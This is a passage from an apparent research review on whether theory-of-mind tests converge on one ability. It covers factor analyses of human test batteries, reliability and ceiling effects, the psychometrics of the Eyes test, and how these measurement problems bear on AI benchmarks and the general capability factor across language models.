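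The correlation between the same two tests also varies a great deal between studies. In adults, the Eyes test's correlation ranged from .14 to .42 with the Strange Stories and from .13 to .41 with the faux pas test. The Eyes test correlated more strongly with a task in which people put cartoon pictures in order and answer questions about them (.43 and .54 in two studies).

*Theory of Mind Measurements and Mechanisms* (Navarro Garcia, 2021), a dissertation that contains an earlier report of Navarro's 2022 study, cites a 2014 meta-analysis that also found higher correlations than Warnell and Redcay did. Their near-zero figures are probably at the low end for adults. A reasonable guess for the correlation between two adult tests of different kinds is between .1 and .3, which is still far too low for either test to substitute for the other.

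### Overlap with general intelligence

To examine what theory-of-mind tests have in common despite their weak correlations, Navarro gave adults both theory-of-mind tests and intelligence tests. The final sample was 203 people aged 18 to 69 who lived in the United States and took part online. They took the Eyes test, the Director Task and the questionnaire about awkward incidents in short stories that Navarro and colleagues had used with students. They also took three tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and three of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary).

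The averages below come from Navarro's table of correlations.

| Pairs of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two crystallised intelligence tests | .53 |
| Two fluid intelligence tests | .47 |
| A theory-of-mind test and a fluid intelligence test | .28 |
| A theory-of-mind test and a crystallised intelligence test | .21 |
| Two theory-of-mind tests | .20 |

The theory-of-mind tests correlated less with each other than with tests of abstract reasoning. The highest correlation between any two of them was .24, for the Eyes test and the short stories. The Eyes test correlated at .41 with Raven's matrices, wordless puzzles in which people pick the figure that completes a pattern.

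Navarro then tried three methods of analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis, a researcher specifies the factors in advance and checks how well they reproduce the observed correlations. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect fit, and Navarro regarded .90 as the minimum acceptable value. A model with a single factor behind all nine tests scored .73. A two-factor model that grouped the theory-of-mind tests with fluid intelligence scored .88.

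The third model gave theory of mind its own factor, but the estimated correlations between that factor and the two intelligence factors were above 1, which is impossible. Such an estimate can arise when the tests in a group share as much with outside tests as they do with each other, because little is then left to define a separate factor. Navarro fixed the model by letting the Eyes test depend on fluid intelligence as well as theory of mind. The revised model scored .89, hardly better than the model without a theory-of-mind factor.

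Exploratory factor analysis, in which the researcher doesn't specify beforehand which tests belong together, suggested two factors. The theory-of-mind tests were again on the same factor as fluid intelligence. When Navarro specified three factors instead, the Eyes test and the Director Task remained on the factor with fluid intelligence, and the third factor mostly reflected the short stories.

The last method, network analysis, does not use factors. It estimates how closely each pair of tests is related when all the other tests are held constant. The short stories were linked more strongly to Raven's matrices (.17) than to the other two theory-of-mind tests (.10 and .06). The Eyes test and the Director Task had no direct link, which suggests that their original correlation of .17 came from what both share with the other tests, especially Raven's.

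Navarro concludes that the tests don't measure a single theory of mind, but also that theory of mind is more than a by-product of intelligence. The data support the first conclusion much better than the second. The model with a separate theory-of-mind factor had to be adjusted using the same data before it fitted about as well as the model without one. The battery also had only three theory-of-mind tests. A battery with several tests of each kind might separate social abilities from reasoning more clearly.

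### A weak factor in three tests

Montgomery and colleagues gave five tests to a much more uniform group, 207 American undergraduates with an average age of 19. Four of the tests were a ten-item version of the Eyes test, the animated triangles, the Strange Stories and a higher-order belief test with questions about up to six layers of mental states. For the fifth, the students rated their own ability to see things from others' point of view.

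| | Triangles | Strange Stories | Higher-order belief | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eyes test** | .07 | .08 | .11 | −.03 |
| **Triangles** | | .18 | .19 | .16 |
| **Strange Stories** | | | .27 | .10 |
| **Higher-order belief** | | | | .10 |

The average of the ten correlations is .12. The highest, .27, is between the Strange Stories and the higher-order belief test. With a correlation of that size, about 59 of every 100 people in the top half on one test would also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. The correlation hardly changed when Montgomery and colleagues controlled for age, vocabulary, socioeconomic status and executive function (the ability to direct attention, hold things in mind and switch between rules), so differences in vocabulary don't explain most of it.

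Factor analysis produced two factors, with eigenvalues of 1.54 and 1.03. The first accounted for 31% of the variance in the five tests, barely more than the 28% expected if all five correlated at .10, so it is far from dominant. The second combined high scores on the Eyes test with low self-ratings, and Montgomery and colleagues call it uninterpretable. It may well be noise, because they kept factors with eigenvalues above 1. Eigenvalues always average 1, so some will exceed it even when the tests have nothing in common.

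The first factor covers the Strange Stories, the higher-order belief test and the triangles. Montgomery and colleagues call it "protagonist perspective" because all three tests require people to explain or predict what characters in a narrative do by attributing mental states to them. The reported loadings of .62 to .69 overstate the factor's strength. In the one-factor model, loadings of .67 for the Strange Stories and .69 for higher-order belief would imply a correlation of .46, but the observed correlation is .27. The reported loadings are too high because they are for components, which also include some of the variance specific to each test. Loadings calculated from the three correlations are about .51 for the Strange Stories, .53 for higher-order belief and .36 for the triangles. With these loadings, the factor would account for between 13% and 29% of the variance in each test.

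The result also only partly fits the theory that Montgomery and colleagues set out to test. Quesque and Rossetti had proposed that a true theory-of-mind test makes people represent someone else's mental state while keeping it apart from their own. By that standard, the Strange Stories and false-belief tests should group together, along with self-rated perspective-taking, but not the triangles or the Eyes test. The Strange Stories and higher-order belief did group together, without the Eyes test, but the group included the triangles and not self-rated perspective-taking. Perhaps the common element is skill at following and explaining a narrative, which Montgomery and colleagues suggest as a subject for further research.

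They advise researchers to use several tests and to consider analysing the scores separately, because a composite score would hide real differences in what the tests measure.

### Evidence for one factor in children

The case for a single ability is strongest for young children and explicit false-belief tasks. Butterfill (2022), in *Folk Psychologies and Social Cognition*, cites evidence that many variants of the task depend on one competence from about age three onwards. The variants differ in whether the child watches the events or takes part in them, and in whether the false belief is about where something is, what kind of thing it is, or whether two things are the same thing. Butterfill quotes the psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, who writes that children master such tasks at about the same time and that performance on them is "highly inter-correlated".

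One apparent exception was the understanding that people think of things under particular descriptions. Oedipus believes that Jocasta is beautiful, but he doesn't necessarily believe that his mother is, because he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother. In earlier studies, children who passed the standard false-belief tasks still failed tasks that tested this understanding. Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, gave 119 children aged three to six a much simpler task and found that this understanding emerges together with the understanding of false beliefs. Children in the earlier studies had apparently failed because the tasks were too difficult.

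Spontaneous tests do not show this unity. Rakoczy, in the passage that Butterfill quotes, reports no systematic correlations between different types of these tests, or even between tests of the same type. *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind tasks* (Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy, 2018) compared closely matched explicit and spontaneous tasks in 84 children aged three to six and found different patterns of success. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and Schuwerk (2024) explain that psychologists disagree about what infants are doing in such tests. Some think infants already understand beliefs, others think they use a simpler and largely separate system, and still others think they only react to what they see.

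Even explicit tasks can correlate just because the children differ in age. Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks and most five-year-olds pass them. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of both, and 20% of the younger children and 80% of the older ones pass each of two tasks. The tasks will correlate at .36 in the whole sample even if, within each age group, success on one is unrelated to success on the other. The gap between old and new AI models has the same effect on a panel that includes both.

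Age is probably not the whole explanation, however. Psychologists in Munich tested the same 155 children at about four, five and six, so each analysis covered a narrow age range. The tasks included false belief, hidden emotions and awareness of one's own ignorance. A Rasch model with one dimension fitted reasonably well at each age.

The main evidence for one factor in older children comes from *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2016). Devine and Hughes gave 460 children aged 7 to 13 the Strange Stories and the Silent Film task, in which children watch short clips from a silent film and explain why a character acted as they did. Two total scores are too few to test a one-factor model, so they analysed the individual stories and clips. One factor fitted well, and the children's ranking on it was much the same a month later. Navarro notes, though, that a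 two-factor model also fitted well.

Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement of "Advanced" Theory of Mind*, repeated the analysis with far more children. One factor accounted for performance on both tests in a sample of 1,135 children aged 7 to 13, and again in a second sample of 1,020. This result deserves considerable weight because it was replicated and both samples were much larger than those in any of the adult batteries.

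This result comes from a narrow set of tests, however. Both tests present short scenes of deception, misunderstanding and the like. The child writes an explanation, and a marker gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it refers to the character's mental states. A factor could come partly from this shared format. Devine and colleagues recognised that the factor might reflect how much children write, or a habit of mentioning mental states whether or not they fit the scene, and designed their analysis to check for both.

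Some evidence suggests that the factor extends a little further. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study of 137 ten-year-olds in which the Strange Stories and the animated triangles correlated at .34 and loaded on one factor. *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic*, a recent study, used the Silent Film task, the Strange Stories and the triangles together. In support of this combination, it cites a finding that children's false-belief scores at the start of primary school predict their scores on each of the three tests at the end.

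Two theory-of-mind tests may correlate for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study of visual perception, included the Eyes test and the Strange Stories. In 89 people, 35 of them children, the two tests correlated at .42. That is consistent with a single ability, but the Eyes test also correlated at .35 with the control stories, which are about physical events. The adults did much better than the children on the Eyes test, so age may explain part of both correlations. Reading ability and general reasoning could explain more.

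### Batteries with several factors

Osterhaus, Koerber and Sodian (2016) tested whether a single ability explained primary-school children's performance on a wider range of tests, and rejected that idea in favour of three factors. Montgomery and colleagues report that the sample was 466 children and that the first factor, social reasoning, included higher-order false belief, the Strange Stories and the Eyes test. The second was reasoning about ambiguous information. The third was recognising when someone has broken a social norm, which is close to what a faux pas test requires.

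The three factors also differed in how they related to age and language. Children improved with age on the two kinds of reasoning but not on recognising broken norms, and language development predicted only social reasoning. These differences make it less likely that the three factors are a statistical accident. A total score would hide them, because two children with the same total could be at different stages of development.

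Montgomery and colleagues cite a study of people aged 11 to 25 that supported a different division, with one component for inferring mental states directly from cues such as the eyes and another for reasoning about them in words. The Eyes test would belong to the first and the Strange Stories to the second, but Osterhaus and colleagues found that both tests loaded on the same factor.

There is less evidence about autistic adults. Navarro describes a 2017 study by Brewer, Young and Barnett in which the items of one theory-of-mind test fell into two components in a sample of autistic adults. This suggests that a single test can measure more than one thing, but it doesn't show how different tests relate to each other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's samples are more informative about that, and several consisted of autistic children, adolescents or adults. The Strange Stories did not correlate significantly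 with the Eyes test in 100 autistic children or in 90 autistic adolescents, so the weak relation is not limited to people who find the tests easy.

Asgarizadeh, Shoumali and Tahan (2025), in *The common structure of mentalizing*, found ten factors, the most of any study in this section. They combined items from eight existing measures and tested 947 people in three studies. Two of the most important factors were "Nonmentalizing-Self" and "Emotion/Impulse Dysregulation". Factors like these concern how people understand and manage their own minds, whereas false-belief tests measure whether people can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The ten factors show how broadly the concept can be defined, but they are weak evidence about whether the standard tests share an ability.

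### The reply that the tests measure different things

*Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post responding to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, argues that the weak correlations between the tests are what we should have expected, because each test covers a different subject. The Eyes test is about detecting emotion in a face, the Strange Stories about making sense of behaviour in a narrative, the triangles about attributing feelings to moving shapes, and the faux pas test about noticing social blunders. Each could be a good test of its own subject and might still draw on something social that is atypical in autism.

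The post also discusses the claim that even false-belief tasks fail to correlate with each other. One of the studies behind that claim was about people with learning disabilities, and another was about cognitive decline in old age. In a third, preschoolers' results on the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks were unrelated, but each task correlated with a different theory-of-mind task. The child also has to follow a story in the Sally-Anne task, while the Smarties task has no story but a more complicated question. These are good reasons to give a few exceptions less weight than the evidence that explicit false-belief tasks correlate.

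Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite two studies in which the Strange Stories and the faux pas test failed to correlate significantly, particularly after controlling for language comprehension. The post describes these tests as the most closely related pair, but wrongly says that Gernsbacher and Yergeau don't mention how far they converge. Yeung and colleagues list a correlation of .11 between the two tests in adults. If even these two barely correlate, it is harder to believe that the others share an important social factor.

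Still, the general argument is a sound defence of the individual tests. A thermometer isn't faulty because its readings don't correlate with a barometer's. But the same argument undermines a reflective total, because if the faux pas test and the Eyes test measure different things, their sum is not a better measurement of either. Anyone who defends the tests this way has to find other evidence that their total estimates one underlying ability, or give up that claim.

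### What the results imply for a total

Psychologists still debate whether theory of mind is a single entity (Dowker and Frye, 2025, *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*). The main studies using test batteries support different answers, partly because they used different tests.

| Study | People | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devine and Hughes | 460 children aged 7–13 | Strange Stories, Silent Film | One factor fits, but so do two |
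| Osterhaus and colleagues | 466 primary-school children | Higher-order belief, Strange Stories, Eyes test and others | Three factors |
| Hayward and Homer | 107 children aged 7–13 | Six tests for older children | No clear common factor |
| Warnell and Redcay | Preschoolers, school-age children and adults | A varied battery for each group | Minimal correlations; no clear factor in adults |
| Navarro | 203 adults | Three theory-of-mind tests, six intelligence tests | Theory-of-mind tests share a factor with fluid intelligence |
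| Devine and colleagues | 1,135 and 1,020 children aged 7–13 | Strange Stories, Silent Film | One factor in both samples |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 207 students | Five varied tests | One weak factor behind three tests; a second factor with no clear meaning |

When test scores share no common factor, as in Warnell and Redcay's adults, their total can only be a formative index, defined by the tests and weights chosen for it. There may be good reasons for those choices, but a high total doesn't imply that a person would do well on a theory-of-mind test outside the battery.

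Finding several factors doesn't necessarily rule out a total score. Yeung and colleagues require two things before treating factors as parts of one ability. Tests of each part should load on their own factor, and the factors should correlate with each other. Psychologists have found that pattern for executive function. If theory of mind had the same structure, a researcher could report a score for each part and an overall score. If the factors hardly correlated, only the separate scores would have a clear meaning.

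If a single factor underlies scores on a few similar tests, that justifies adding those scores up. Devine and colleagues therefore have good grounds for totalling children's scores for explaining silent films and Strange Stories. Their result doesn't justify including the Eyes test or the Director Task in the total, and giving the total a more specific name, such as "explaining characters' behaviour", would make that limit obvious.

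A factor shared with intelligence creates a different problem, because it may make the total appear to work. From the published correlations, we can calculate that an equally weighted total of Navarro's three theory-of-mind tests would correlate at about .52 with Raven's matrices, a wordless pattern puzzle, but none of the three tests correlates at more than .28 with the sum of the other two. The total would therefore predict someone's score on Raven's matrices better than any two of the tests predict their score on the third.

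## Whether weak human correlations come from poor tests or separate abilities

Two theory-of-mind tests can correlate weakly even when one ability influences both. The scores may depend mostly on chance, or the tests may be so easy that nearly everyone does well. One test may require careful reading and the other skill at interpreting faces, or one of them may not require any reasoning about minds. If these faults explain the low correlations, better tests could still reveal a common factor. If they don't, the tests probably measure separate abilities, and improving them won't justify treating their total as a measure of one underlying ability.

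### Correcting for unreliability

Luck weakens correlations by a predictable amount. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use a formula that Spearman devised for this, which we can rearrange as:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The "true" correlation between two tests is the one we would find if neither contained any error. If it is .50 and both tests have a reliability of .60, researchers will observe a correlation of about .30. Dividing .30 by .60 recovers the .50.

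Gernsbacher and Yergeau report a pooled correlation of .089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test. If both tests had a reliability of .50, the same correction would raise it to only about .18. For noise to reduce a true correlation of .50 to .089, both reliabilities would have to be about .18, so more than four fifths of the variation in scores would be error.

The two tests are more reliable than that. Yeung and colleagues found an average alpha of .68 for each, which gives a corrected correlation of .13. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, combined reliability estimates from 90 studies and found a similar alpha of .65 for the Eyes test in people without a psychiatric diagnosis.

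Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it misses how much people's scores may vary from day to day. When people took the Eyes test twice, their two scores correlated at .71 on average. The evidence for story tests is thinner. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of the Current Measures of Theory of Mind*, report a retest reliability of .50 for such tests in adults with schizophrenia, and only .31 for false-belief stories. An assumed reliability of .50 is therefore pessimistic but not absurd. Yeung and colleagues found no information about reliability for 30 of their 75 tests.

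Yeung and colleagues also corrected 27 correlations among the eight most popular tests for unreliability. Before the correction, 18 reached .19, and afterwards 21 did. They conclude that unreliability can't fully explain the weak links between tests. This is right, but .19 is a low threshold, so the count doesn't show how much some correlations changed. The highest reported correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test rose from .42 to .62. Two correlations between the Eyes test and the cartoon-ordering task, .43 and .54, rose to .65 and .81. Some pairs of tests may therefore have a substantial relation that is obscured by noise, although the estimate for the cartoon task depends on only two reports of its alpha.

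As a rule of thumb, noise reduces the true correlation between two tests by about a third when each has a reliability near .68. If adult tests of different kinds typically correlate at .1 to .3, their true correlations would be about .15 to .45.

Noise is also a poor explanation for Navarro's finding that theory-of-mind tests correlate less with each other (.20 on average) than with tests of fluid intelligence (.28). Unreliable theory-of-mind tests would lower both correlations, and would lower the first more because both tests in each pair would be noisy. But noise would explain the whole difference only if the intelligence tests were about twice as reliable as the theory-of-mind tests, with reliabilities of .80 and .40, for example.

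### Robust effects and unreliable differences

Tests with a long record of use can still be unreliable, as Hedge and colleagues showed with well-known tasks from experimental psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. This effect appeared in every attempt of a large replication project. Yet when Hedge and colleagues gave the Stroop task and six others to students twice, three weeks apart, the size of a student's Stroop effect had a retest reliability of only .60 in one sample and .66 in another. Across all the tasks, the reliabilities of the main measures ranged from 0 to .82.

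The reason is that "reliable" has two meanings. Experimenters want an effect that nearly everyone shows to a similar degree, whereas a researcher who wants to rank people needs them to differ. If we ignore overall changes between sessions, such as practice effects, the reliability of a ranking is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A test with an error variance of 10 has a reliability of .75 when the variance between people is 30, but .50 in a more uniform group where that variance is 10. In these experiments, the students' answers to a questionnaire about impulsiveness had reliabilities of .70 to .91, so the students were not simply erratic.

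Similarly, of the 75 theory-of-mind tests that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, researchers designed 43 to detect differences between groups, such as people with and without a diagnosis, and only 26 to detect differences between individuals. A test can detect group differences and still rank healthy adults badly. For example, Tsui and colleagues found that the Hinting Task, in which people explain what a character means by an indirect remark, had an alpha of .71 for people with schizophrenia but .55 for people without a diagnosis. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor reliability is a problem in group studies too, because it makes the measured difference between groups smaller.

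Correcting for noise doesn't always show that a set of tests measures one ability. Hedge and colleagues used two measures of how well students could hold back a response, and the correlation between them rose from .52 to .90 after correction. Most psychologists would group these measures with the Stroop task and another test of ignoring distractions, as tests of one kind of self-control. But the corrected correlation between the Stroop task and the distraction test was only .25, and some negative correlations between other pairs became more negative, which casts doubt on a common ability.

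Researchers can also make a noisy task more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of the Stroop task and similar tasks that reliably measured individual differences in under 100 trials per task. If psychologists did the same for theory-of-mind tests and the correlations stayed low, the case for separate abilities would be much stronger.

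### Ceiling effects

A test has a ceiling effect when so many people score near the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. Yeung and colleagues counted a test as having a ceiling effect if its average score was above 85% of the maximum. By that measure, 29 tests had one, or 49% of those with the necessary data. The table shows the average scores they found for the eight most popular tests.

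| Test | Average score | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon-ordering task | 92% | .65 |
| Strange Stories | 87% | .68 |
| Faux pas | 86% | .87 |
| Imposing Memory Test (who thinks what in a story) | 82% | .86 |
| Hinting Task | 81% | .55 |
| Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition | 74% | .76 |
| Eyes test | 72% | .68 |
| Animated triangles (how well the description fits) | 65% | .80 |

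The alphas for the triangles and the Imposing Memory Test come from one study each. Tsui and colleagues list a much lower alpha for the triangles, .54, in people without a diagnosis.

Ceilings reduce correlations less than one might expect. Suppose two tests would correlate at .50 if both were hard enough to avoid a ceiling, and scores follow a bell curve. If one test is so easy that half the participants get full marks, the correlation falls to .43. If 80% get full marks, it falls to .33. If both tests also have a reliability of .68, the correlations fall further, to .29 and .22. This calculation exaggerates the loss because a ceiling also lowers alpha, so its effect is partly counted twice. Even so, both results are well above the pooled correlation of .089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test.

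Two tests without ceiling effects give more support to a common ability. The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition asks multiple-choice questions about a film of a dinner date. One study found that it correlated at .30 with the Eyes test, or .42 after correction. But Yeh and colleagues classify both tests as also measuring emotion perception, so the correlation may come from skill at reading faces and voices.

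### Differences in format

Theory-of-mind tests use text, photographs, cartoons and film, and they ask people to choose an answer, write an explanation or put pictures in order. Differences in format can weaken the correlation between two tests, and a shared format can strengthen it. The two tests that correlated most strongly in Montgomery and colleagues' student battery were both based on stories, which may have strengthened their correlation.

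Researchers also change a test's format without changing its name. For example, some present the Hinting Task as stories and others as videos. Of 31 tests with open-ended questions, 10 were scored differently across studies. One study's alpha may therefore not apply to another study's version, which makes every correction for unreliability less certain.

The Strange Stories and the faux pas test both ask people to explain short stories in their own words, so they should correlate well if differences in format are the main cause of weak correlations. Yeung and colleagues found a correlation of only .11 between them, and correcting for measurement noise raises it only to .14. Noise and format therefore seem unlikely to explain such a low result, although this is only one correlation and both tests have ceiling effects.

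### Tests that may not require theory of mind

Quesque and Rossetti argue in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) that most classic tests do not require people to represent another person's mental state. They propose two criteria for a test that does. People must pass it by inferring mental states rather than through a simpler process such as learned associations (the mentalising criterion), and they must keep the other person's mental state separate from their own (the non-merging criterion).

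The Sally-Anne task illustrates the second criterion. The child knows that the marble is in the box and will answer wrongly if they assume that Sally knows it too. According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, Quesque and Rossetti consider false-belief tasks adequate. In the Eyes test, by contrast, a test-taker can match an expression to a word without holding any view that conflicts with that of the person in the photograph.

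Tsui and colleagues applied the two criteria to the tests in their review. The Strange Stories, the faux pas test, the Hinting Task and the dinner-date film met both. The cartoon-ordering task met only the first, and the Eyes test and the animated triangles met neither. On this view, the weak correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test shows only that the Eyes test doesn't belong in a theory-of-mind battery.

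Some correlations fit this account. Yeung and colleagues list a correlation of .50 between the Strange Stories and a video-based test for adults that also passes both criteria. That video test correlated at only .12 to .17 with the triangles. But the faux pas test passes both criteria and barely correlates with the Strange Stories, while the Eyes test fails both and has some of the highest correlations on the list. Failing the criteria is a good reason to question what a test measures, but the criteria don't predict very well which tests will correlate.

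The second criterion is also disputed. Tsui and colleagues object that people can hardly understand others without drawing on their own experience, and that the criteria neglect the understanding of emotions. Yeung and colleagues add that tests chosen this way might measure only the ability to distinguish oneself from others, which is one part of theory of mind.

Many of the tests that meet both criteria are easy for healthy adults, who average 91% on combined first- and second-order false-belief tasks. Dropping the Eyes test and the triangles would remove two tests without ceiling effects and keep several that have them. The dinner-date film is one of the few popular tests that meet both criteria and are hard enough for healthy adults' scores to vary.

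### Items in the Eyes test

The Eyes test can be used to check whether questions that share a format correlate. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) analysed the test's items in nine existing datasets, each with 558 to 9,267 people.

The average correlation between items had a median of .12 across datasets. A one-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index between .46 and .86, below the chosen minimum of .95. Two other measures of fit were acceptable in seven datasets, but such measures are poor at detecting a wrong model when the correlations are low. Splitting the items by whether the expression was positive, negative or neutral barely improved the fit, and a search for other groupings found none that were consistent across datasets.

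Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test shows poor psychometric properties*, found weak correlations even between photographs with the same correct answer. In a sample of 1,181 US adults, the two "cautious" items correlated at .10 and the two "interested" items at .15. If recognising caution were a stable skill, we might expect people who saw it in one pair of eyes to be more likely to see it in the other. Single items are always noisy, however, so weak correlations between them are less surprising than weak correlations between whole tests.

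The test looks better when judged by alpha. In the largest of the nine datasets, alpha was .70, even though a typical item had a loading of .34, which means the factor accounted for only about 12% of the variance in such an item. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, make a related criticism of a study that had described the test's reliability as acceptable to good. The total score was fairly reliable, at .74 to .80, when counting everything the items had in common, but the general factor, the only one that influences every item, accounted for just 32% to 50% of the variance in the total.

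Alpha is too high a reliability estimate for correcting the correlation between the Eyes test's general factor and the Strange Stories. Replacing the Eyes test's alpha of .68 with .40 raises the corrected correlation from .13 to .17, which is still low.

The general factor might not be theory of mind. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) selected a shorter set of the test's items that did correlate with one another. Scores on this set were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to emotion perception. A later meta-analysis, cited by Higgins, Ross and colleagues, found that the full test correlates more strongly with emotion-perception tests than with other theory-of-mind tests.

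### The case for separate abilities

The tests' faults lower correlations enough to change how we should read the human studies. Without those faults, typical correlations of .1 to .3 might be .15 to .45, or slightly higher where ceiling effects are severe. If every pair of tests had a true correlation of .15, a common factor would account for 15% of the variance in each test's error-free scores. At .45, it would account for a substantial 45%, though some of that would reflect general reasoning or vocabulary. The adult studies can't rule out a factor of that size across well-chosen tests, but they make it very unlikely that one ability is the main influence on all the popular ones.

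Separate abilities best explain the weak correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test, because measurement noise and ceiling effects together are too small to account for it. For tests that meet Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, there is too little evidence to decide between poor tests and separate abilities. Yeung and colleagues recommend giving the same people several tests of each proposed ability and estimating the factors underlying the scores, since a factor leaves out each test's errors and incidental demands. They note that researchers have done this with children and adolescents but not yet with adults.

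### Which of these problems affect AI benchmarks

Noise is easier to reduce for AI models than for people, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions and repeat each one. But many sub-tests are short. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 6 points. If the true scores of the models on a panel have a standard deviation of 5 points, the sub-test's reliability is .44, and two such sub-tests could not correlate above .44 even if they measured exactly the same thing. With 500 questions, reliability would be .89. With 50 questions and a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be .93, so a benchmark can look reliable just because the panel mixes strong and weak models. Ceilings affect models' scores in the same way as people's.

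Format probably has the opposite effect in AI benchmarks, raising the correlations between sub-tests. Many language-model benchmarks present every sub-test as text, often with multiple-choice answers, so a model that reads long passages well or is good at eliminating wrong options will score higher on all of them. Strong correlations would therefore be weaker evidence of a common ability than they are in a human battery. If the correlations were weak despite the shared format, that would be stronger evidence of separate abilities.

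It is harder to tell whether a test requires theory of mind when it is given to an AI model. Quesque and Rossetti's criteria depend on what a person must do to succeed. A child can't pass a false-belief test by reporting where the marble is, but a language model may have been trained on hundreds of versions of the story and learned that the answer is usually the first location. The test could therefore meet both criteria for children but fail the first one for the model.

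The answer key can also introduce errors. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues could see which words people had chosen in six datasets. In each one, two to four items of the Eyes test had a wrong answer that more than a quarter of participants picked. In a Chinese study they cite, over 60% of participants chose the same "wrong" word for one photograph, and the researchers changed the key. A model that gave that majority's answer would lose a point under the original key, so its score would partly depend on whose judgement the benchmark's makers had adopted.

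## Studies that compare test scores across many AI models

Researchers can test directly whether scores on theory-of-mind sub-tests rise and fall together in AI models by giving the same sub-tests to many models and correlating the results. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) proposed comparing models with people on each test in a battery and then checking whether the tests converge in either group. Trott, Rivière and Jones took up the question in a 2026 workshop paper, *Do different theory of mind tasks for LLMs measure the same thing?* *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the workshop paper for the point that convergence between tasks needs its own evidence.

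The other evidence is less direct. Most of it comes from panels of models that were given many tests, of which only one or two, or none, measured theory of mind. In these panels, models' scores on ordinary benchmarks correlate very strongly with one another, far more than people's scores on theory-of-mind tests do. This is the best argument for describing a model with one number, but a much weaker argument for calling that number theory of mind.

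### The general capability factor

A model that does well on one standard benchmark tends to do well on most others. The factor that accounts for this pattern is called the general capability factor.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) factor-analyzed 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. They used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method retains a factor only if it explains more variance than random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above .76 on it.

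Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern in a smaller set of 19 models scored on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer gives the usual figure in human intelligence research as 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which put the general factor at about 66%.

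The factor's strength depends on which models are included. Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

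Krakauer attributes the peak to laboratories all scaling up the same recipe in 2023, which improved their models on everything at once. The later fall coincides with the arrival of models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the data supporting it are limited. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variance by chance, so the observed 64% is almost uninformative. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor. The drop from 92% to 80% is better evidence, although it depends on only fifteen models.

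The first component's share of the variance hardly fell when Krakauer added models one by one in order of release and kept the old ones in. It stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. Mixing old and new models can produce a strong factor by itself, as in the earlier example. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. On the five benchmarks, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Models released at the same time therefore also differ in general capability, so the factor doesn't only reflect progress over time.

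Krakauer also looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that general capability had masked specialised strengths. But the subtraction would produce almost the same average whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have about the same loading on the first component, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and their average correlation must be close to −.25. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at .59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at .53, so there may be separate clusters for hard reasoning and routine execution, but these clusters concern only the 10% of variance that the first component left over.

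A total score for general capability therefore has much better support than a total score for theory of mind has in adults. But a plain average may not be the best way to calculate it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) compared average scores on the Hugging Face Leaderboard, a public ranking, with estimates of the models' positions on underlying factors. A plain average gives every part the same weight, whereas a psychometric model can give more weight to the parts that are most sensitive to the factor.

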